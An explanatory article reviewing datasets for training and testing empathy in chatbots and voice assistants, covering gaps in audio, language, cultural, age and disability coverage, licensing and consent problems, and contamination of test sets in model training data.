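Even an accurately named dataset can leave out most of the people a chatbot will talk to. In the broadest survey, Hasan and colleagues searched ten academic databases for research on detecting empathy with machine learning. They screened 849 records and kept 82 papers, published between 2013 and May 2025. Of these, 57 used text, 15 used audiovisual recordings, 7 used audio and 3 used physiological signals such as brain activity.

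The survey covers 45 datasets. It sorts them by who is involved and by whether a label describes part of an interaction or all of it.

| Situation | Datasets | Public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's response | 11 | 7 | Essays about news articles |
| Two parties, labels on parts of the interaction | 12 | 8 | MEDIC |
| Two parties, labels on the whole interaction | 17 | 9 | EmpathicStories++ |
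| Emotional contagion (one person's feelings setting off similar ones in another) | 4 | 1 | OMG-Empathy |
| A group | 1 | 0 | Online lectures |
| Total | 45 | 25 | |

The total number of datasets overstates their variety. NewsEssay appears in four versions, and one set of essays by pre-medical students appears three times with different labels. Counting each such group once leaves about 35 datasets.

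Some entries also need checking. The survey lists EmpatheticDialogues as having "empathic" and "not empathic" labels, but *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* confirms that the original has no empathy labels. The survey's labels come from researchers who, as a shortcut, counted everything in EmpatheticDialogues as empathic and everything in a Reddit forum for casual conversation as not empathic. A model could do well on a test with these labels just by distinguishing paid workers' chats from Reddit posts.

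### Empty cells for voices and partners

Outsiders labelled 30 of the 45 datasets, and participants labelled 13. Hasan and colleagues have no category for partner reports, so they count NewsConvD, in which people rate their partner's empathy after discussing a news article, as self-labelled.

The next table includes two newer datasets. KokoroChat, described in *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), contains Japanese text counselling sessions, each rated by the person playing the client. EmpSpeech, from Columbia University, contains English speech. It is in the audio row because the team built it to study voices, although the clips come from YouTube videos.

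| | Self-report | Partner report | Observer or software label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | EmpatheticDialogues; also NewsEssay | None of the eleven; NewsConvD, Empathic Conversations, KokoroChat | EDOS, Social-IQA; also EPITOME |
| Audio | None | None | None of the eleven; EmpSpeech |
| Video, usually with sound | IEMOCAP, SEND, OMG-Empathy, CANDOR; also EmpathicStories++ | CANDOR | IEMOCAP, MELD, M3ED, MEDIC, SEND, Social-IQ |

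None of Hasan and colleagues' 45 datasets fills the two empty audio cells either. CANDOR fills the partner cell for video, but its survey covers topics such as enjoyment and liking, not empathy. Voice assistant developers therefore have no recordings in which the person who heard a reply rated how understanding it sounded.

### Columbia's recordings of empathetic speech

Chen, Chen and colleagues noted in *Detecting Empathy in Speech* (2024) that nobody had released a public dataset of empathetic speech in English. They searched YouTube for terms such as "empathetic training" and collected 346 videos, totaling about 53 hours. The videos include therapy scenes, interviews, films and talks, and 62% of the speech is acted.

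Ten annotators divided 65 of the videos into 1,718 sentences and labelled 771 sentences empathetic and the rest neutral. They also assigned four stages: putting the person at ease, asking questions, rephrasing what the person said, and proposing solutions. Unlike EPITOME, this scheme treats advice as part of empathy.

The empathetic sentences were on average lower in pitch, quieter and slower. A model given only the words was 53% accurate, and one also given measurements of the voice was 78% accurate. The paper describes the data as balanced, but its separate accuracies for the two labels imply that about two thirds of the validation sentences were empathetic, so always answering "empathetic" would be about 66% accurate. When both labels are weighted equally, accuracy was 52% from words alone and 74% with the voice, so the voice still helped a lot. The sentences last three seconds on average,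 which leaves little text to judge, as in the empathetic example "Hey, we all do."

In a later thesis, *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics* (2026), first author Chen cautions that the slow, quiet delivery may be a "therapist tone" rather than a general sign of empathy, because much of the speech comes from therapist-client conversations. A friend who hears good news would probably sound louder and faster. Chen recommends testing these vocal features on informal conversations and across cultures, and the team is collecting Mandarin recordings.

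### Languages other than English and Chinese

Most of the speech data is in English or Chinese. *FreezeEmpath* (2026) combines ten public speech-emotion datasets, about 110,000 samples in total, to train a spoken chatbot. Only a small share of those samples is in other languages.

Several text datasets for languages other than English have appeared since 2025. *AEConvs* (Alkhathlan and Mirza, 2026) presents Arabic conversations, and *Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) presents a Korean test called KoED. *EmplifAI* (2026) covers Japanese dialogues about chronic illness. *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS* (2025) and *KMI* (2025) describe motivational interviewing in Spanish and Korean. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) uses Bangla counselling cases, and the survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) lists a Persian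 dataset, HamRaz.

| Language | Dataset | Material | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | AEConvs | 4,120 conversations typed by 85 native speakers | Formal Arabic only |
| Bangla | No name | 50 cases from Facebook, television and student questionnaires | Very small |
| Japanese | KokoroChat | 6,589 one-hour text sessions | Role-played |
| Japanese | EmplifAI | Short dialogues | Chronic illness only |
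| Korean | KoED | 1,360 dialogues | For testing, not training |
| Korean | KMI | Counselling dialogues | Generated by software |
| Persian | HamRaz | 4,000 counselling dialogues | Generated by software |
| Spanish | MIDAS | Transcripts of educational videos | Possibly scripted |

These languages therefore have some coverage, but it is thin. AEConvs, for example, misses everyday Arabic speech. Its writers had to use Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, rather than the dialect an upset person is more likely to type in. They also had to avoid emojis, very short answers and controversial topics, including religion.

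Translating an English dataset is cheaper but introduces errors. Alkhathlan and Mirza found that a machine translation of EmpatheticDialogues turned "This scared the hell out of me" into an Arabic sentence meaning that hell was scared of the speaker. Newer translation software makes fewer such mistakes. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to translate support conversations between English and Japanese, and three bilingual annotators rated the translations 5.6 out of 7 on average. But even a fluent translation keeps the situations and customs of the original.

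In an example from Lee and colleagues, an American might respond to someone's birthday with "I hope you get lots of gifts!", while a Korean might ask whether the person had the traditional seaweed soup that morning. To build KoED, two Korean researchers rewrote 1,280 EmpatheticDialogues conversations to suit Korean life and dropped those that didn't fit. They wrote another 80 about *jeong*, a bond that grows through shared experience, and *han*, a mixture of suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing.

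Five language models identified the emotion in an average of 36.8% of the English dialogues and 32.7% of the Korean ones. EXAONE, which was trained on a large amount of Korean text, had the smallest drop, from 31.4% to 30.3%. No model recognised the Korean emotions *jeong* and *han* more than 17.7% of the time, even when given descriptions of them. These results suggest a cultural gap, but the English originals may also have been in the models' training data. The two researchers settled every label by discussion, so the study doesn't show how far other Koreans would agree.

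The quality of replies can also fall in a less common language. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compared three models' replies to 500 messages about subjects such as panic and displacement, in English and Ukrainian. A native Ukrainian speaker rated 300 of the replies from 1 to 5. The naturalness of LLaMA-3.3-70B's replies fell from 3.92 in English to 2.16 in Ukrainian, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's score for cultural fit fell from 3.7 to 2.5. DeepSeek-V3 did as well or slightly better in Ukrainian. The study had only one human rater and its models are no longer current, so its figures are a reason to test each language but not a reliable ranking of the models. Models used as judges disagreed with the rater about cultural fit, so they can't yet replace native speakers.

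Emotion labels exist for many more languages than empathy labels do. *BRIGHTER* (2025) covers 28 languages, and the related collection used in *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) covers 32, 17 of them African. But the texts are mostly social media posts, news headlines and similar material, and the Algerian Arabic sentences come from a translated novel. Labelling a headline "sadness" can help a model recognise a feeling, but it doesn't show how a Hausa or Yoruba speaker would comfort a friend.

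### Cultures, ages and disabilities

A model that handles a language well may still fail to predict how its speakers react. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects situations that provoke different feelings in different cultures. Its test has 10,962 items in seven languages, including 400 in each language that combine text with other media. Among 17 models, answering consistently in a language was not associated with predicting the feelings typical of its culture. *CULEMO* (2025) reports similar difficulties, particularly for cultures whose languages have little training data.

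Audiovisual datasets rarely allow such comparisons. For the bachelor's thesis *Sender Context in Contemporary Emotion Recognition Systems and Databases*, Vasilev (2026) looked for datasets published since 2019 that record personal details of the people expressing emotion, and found four. Those that recorded culture each covered only one, and most participants were young adults. One dataset covers ages 18 to 21 and another 18 to 26. The search was narrow and left out collections such as CANDOR, whose participants were 19 to 66. But CANDOR also has no children and almost nobody past retirement age, two groups to whom companies market companion robots and apps.

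One dataset includes disabled people but labels them in a way that is worse than leaving them out. In Human-Avatar, described by Hasan and colleagues, 50 people interacted with an animated character that displayed six emotions. The dataset's builders labelled every interaction "empathic" if the participant had no disability and "non-empathic" if the participant had Down syndrome or an intellectual disability. The dataset was meant to help diagnose difficulties with social communication, but its labels record whether participants had a disability, not what they felt or did. A model trained on it would learn to rate people with these disabilities as lacking empathy, however kindly they responded.

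### Friends, groups and long relationships

Most empathy datasets involve strangers, actors or counsellors. *AROMA* (2026), a study of the roles AI plays in emotional support, includes 23,863 segments under the heading "peer support". They come from four sources, which contain conversations between paid workers, chats with commercial AI systems, and dialogues between two language models. About a third of the segments come from the model-to-model dialogues. None of the sources was designed to record friends or relatives.

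Friends support each other differently from professionals. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that small talk and talking about oneself are common in peer support, while counselling norms discourage both. The paper uses ESConv, a dataset of support chats between paid workers, as a public example of real peer support, but not as a substitute for private crisis-line conversations.

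Some datasets record conversations between people who know each other, but they mostly lack ratings from the friend who received the support. In the Japanese TUT Emotional Storytelling Corpus, which *I Understand How You Feel* uses, close friends tell each other stories. Seamless Interaction also has many conversations between people who already knew each other.

Group settings are rarer still. The only group dataset in Hasan and colleagues' survey has 63 online lectures by ten teachers, with an expert's score for each teacher's empathy. It is little help in assessing empathy in a group chat. If Ines told Omar and a third flatmate about the job, a remark that comforted her in private might embarrass her in front of someone else. MELD has many group scenes, but its labels cover only each speaker's emotion.

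Long relationships are also missing, apart from the month-long EmpathicStories++ study, whose empathy ratings are about strangers' stories. Users of companion apps may talk to the same system for months, but a model can't learn from a single conversation when to ask about last month's bad news and when not to.

### Replies that make things worse

To learn to avoid hurtful replies, a model needs labelled examples of them. IEMOCAP and MELD contain many hostile replies, but no label marks them as unwelcome. *ER-EDF* (2026) reports that the speech in both datasets is often unempathetic or confrontational, so it uses 8,276 newly generated empathetic replies as examples instead. This gives a model good replies to imitate but discards evidence about what to avoid.

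About 59 of the 346 videos in EmpSpeech (17%) are "anti-empathetic", but the sentence labels distinguish only empathetic from neutral, so they don't identify the harmful remarks. LeadEmpathy, a public set of 770 workplace emails, is more useful because its scores, from -4 to 7, include failures of empathy. But the participants wrote the emails about an invented incident, and outsiders scored them.

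*Incongruent Positivity* (2025) studies well-meant supportive messages whose cheerfulness doesn't suit the situation. "Look on the bright side" can help one person and hurt another, so the recipient's rating is especially valuable. KokoroChat comes closest to providing such ratings. According to *Beyond Reflection* (2026), the person playing the client answers 20 questions, each scored from 0 to 5. But the scores cover a whole hour of conversation, so they don't show which reply was unwelcome.

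### Licences, consent and missing videos

Of the 45 empathy datasets Hasan and colleagues surveyed, 20 are not public, which they attribute to privacy, ethics and legal restrictions. All the surveyed datasets of recorded sessions with real patients or helpline callers are closed, including one of 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline. Patients may agree to be recorded for research or training but not to let strangers download the recording, and removing names doesn't disguise a voice or face. Public counselling data therefore come mostly from role-play and online videos.

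The EmpatheticDialogues licence allows people to copy and adapt the dataset, but not for commercial purposes, so a company can't simply train a paid chatbot on it. The licence also affects datasets adapted from EmpatheticDialogues, such as KoED. DaiKon's recordings were available only to teams in its 2026 contest, which makes its results difficult for anyone else to check.

MELD and M3ED use television clips copyrighted by others. Researchers who share such clips often rely on fair use, a rule in US law that permits some copying without permission. How far it protects them depends on the amount copied and the purpose, and a university experiment is easier to defend than a commercial product. Other countries have different rules.

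Datasets that link to online videos avoid copying them, but the links break when people take the videos down, as has happened with Social-IQ 2.0. Two groups that report scores on the same dataset may then have tested on different videos. People who post a video also haven't necessarily agreed to have their emotions labelled. EmpSpeech includes an interview between a therapist and the singer Katy Perry, who presumably expected an audience but may not have expected this use.

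### Test questions in the training data

A public test can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. This contamination lets a model reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Researchers have looked for Social-IQA's questions in models' training data.

The usual check for contamination compares each test question with every training document and flags documents that share enough n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, with a question. *FLUX* (2026) applied this method to about 62 million documents and nine tests, and found 243 contaminated documents. Of these, 117 overlapped with MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and only one overlapped with Social-IQA.

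*BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, also reports low contamination for the group of commonsense tests that includes Social-IQA. The audit used validation questions because the official test answers are not public. The rates may be low partly because workers wrote the questions from scratch. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 29% contamination for MMLU but only 1% for Winogrande, whose questions were also newly written.

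These results are reassuring but limited. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a check that flags a test item if all its parts appear somewhere in the same document. The check can wrongly flag an item whose parts appear separately in the document, and it misses small changes in wording. If a web page changed "Alex spilled the food" to "Alex dropped the food", an exact search would miss it, although a model could still learn the answer. The FLUX documents also came from one research collection. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models.

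Finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't show how much they raised its score. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) added questions from Social-IQA and six other tests to training data, repeating them 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and kept another 10,000 questions out. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups measures the benefit of having seen the questions, but only someone who controls the training can make this comparison.

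Developers also train openly on these datasets, which a search of web text won't reveal. *FreezeEmpath*'s training mix includes IEMOCAP, MELD and M3ED, so a later test on any of them is fair only if the test portion was kept out of training. *ER-EDF* includes 2,610 generated replies to MELD utterances, and MELD's test set has the same number of utterances. If they are the same utterances, a system trained on those replies has already been exposed to the whole test set.
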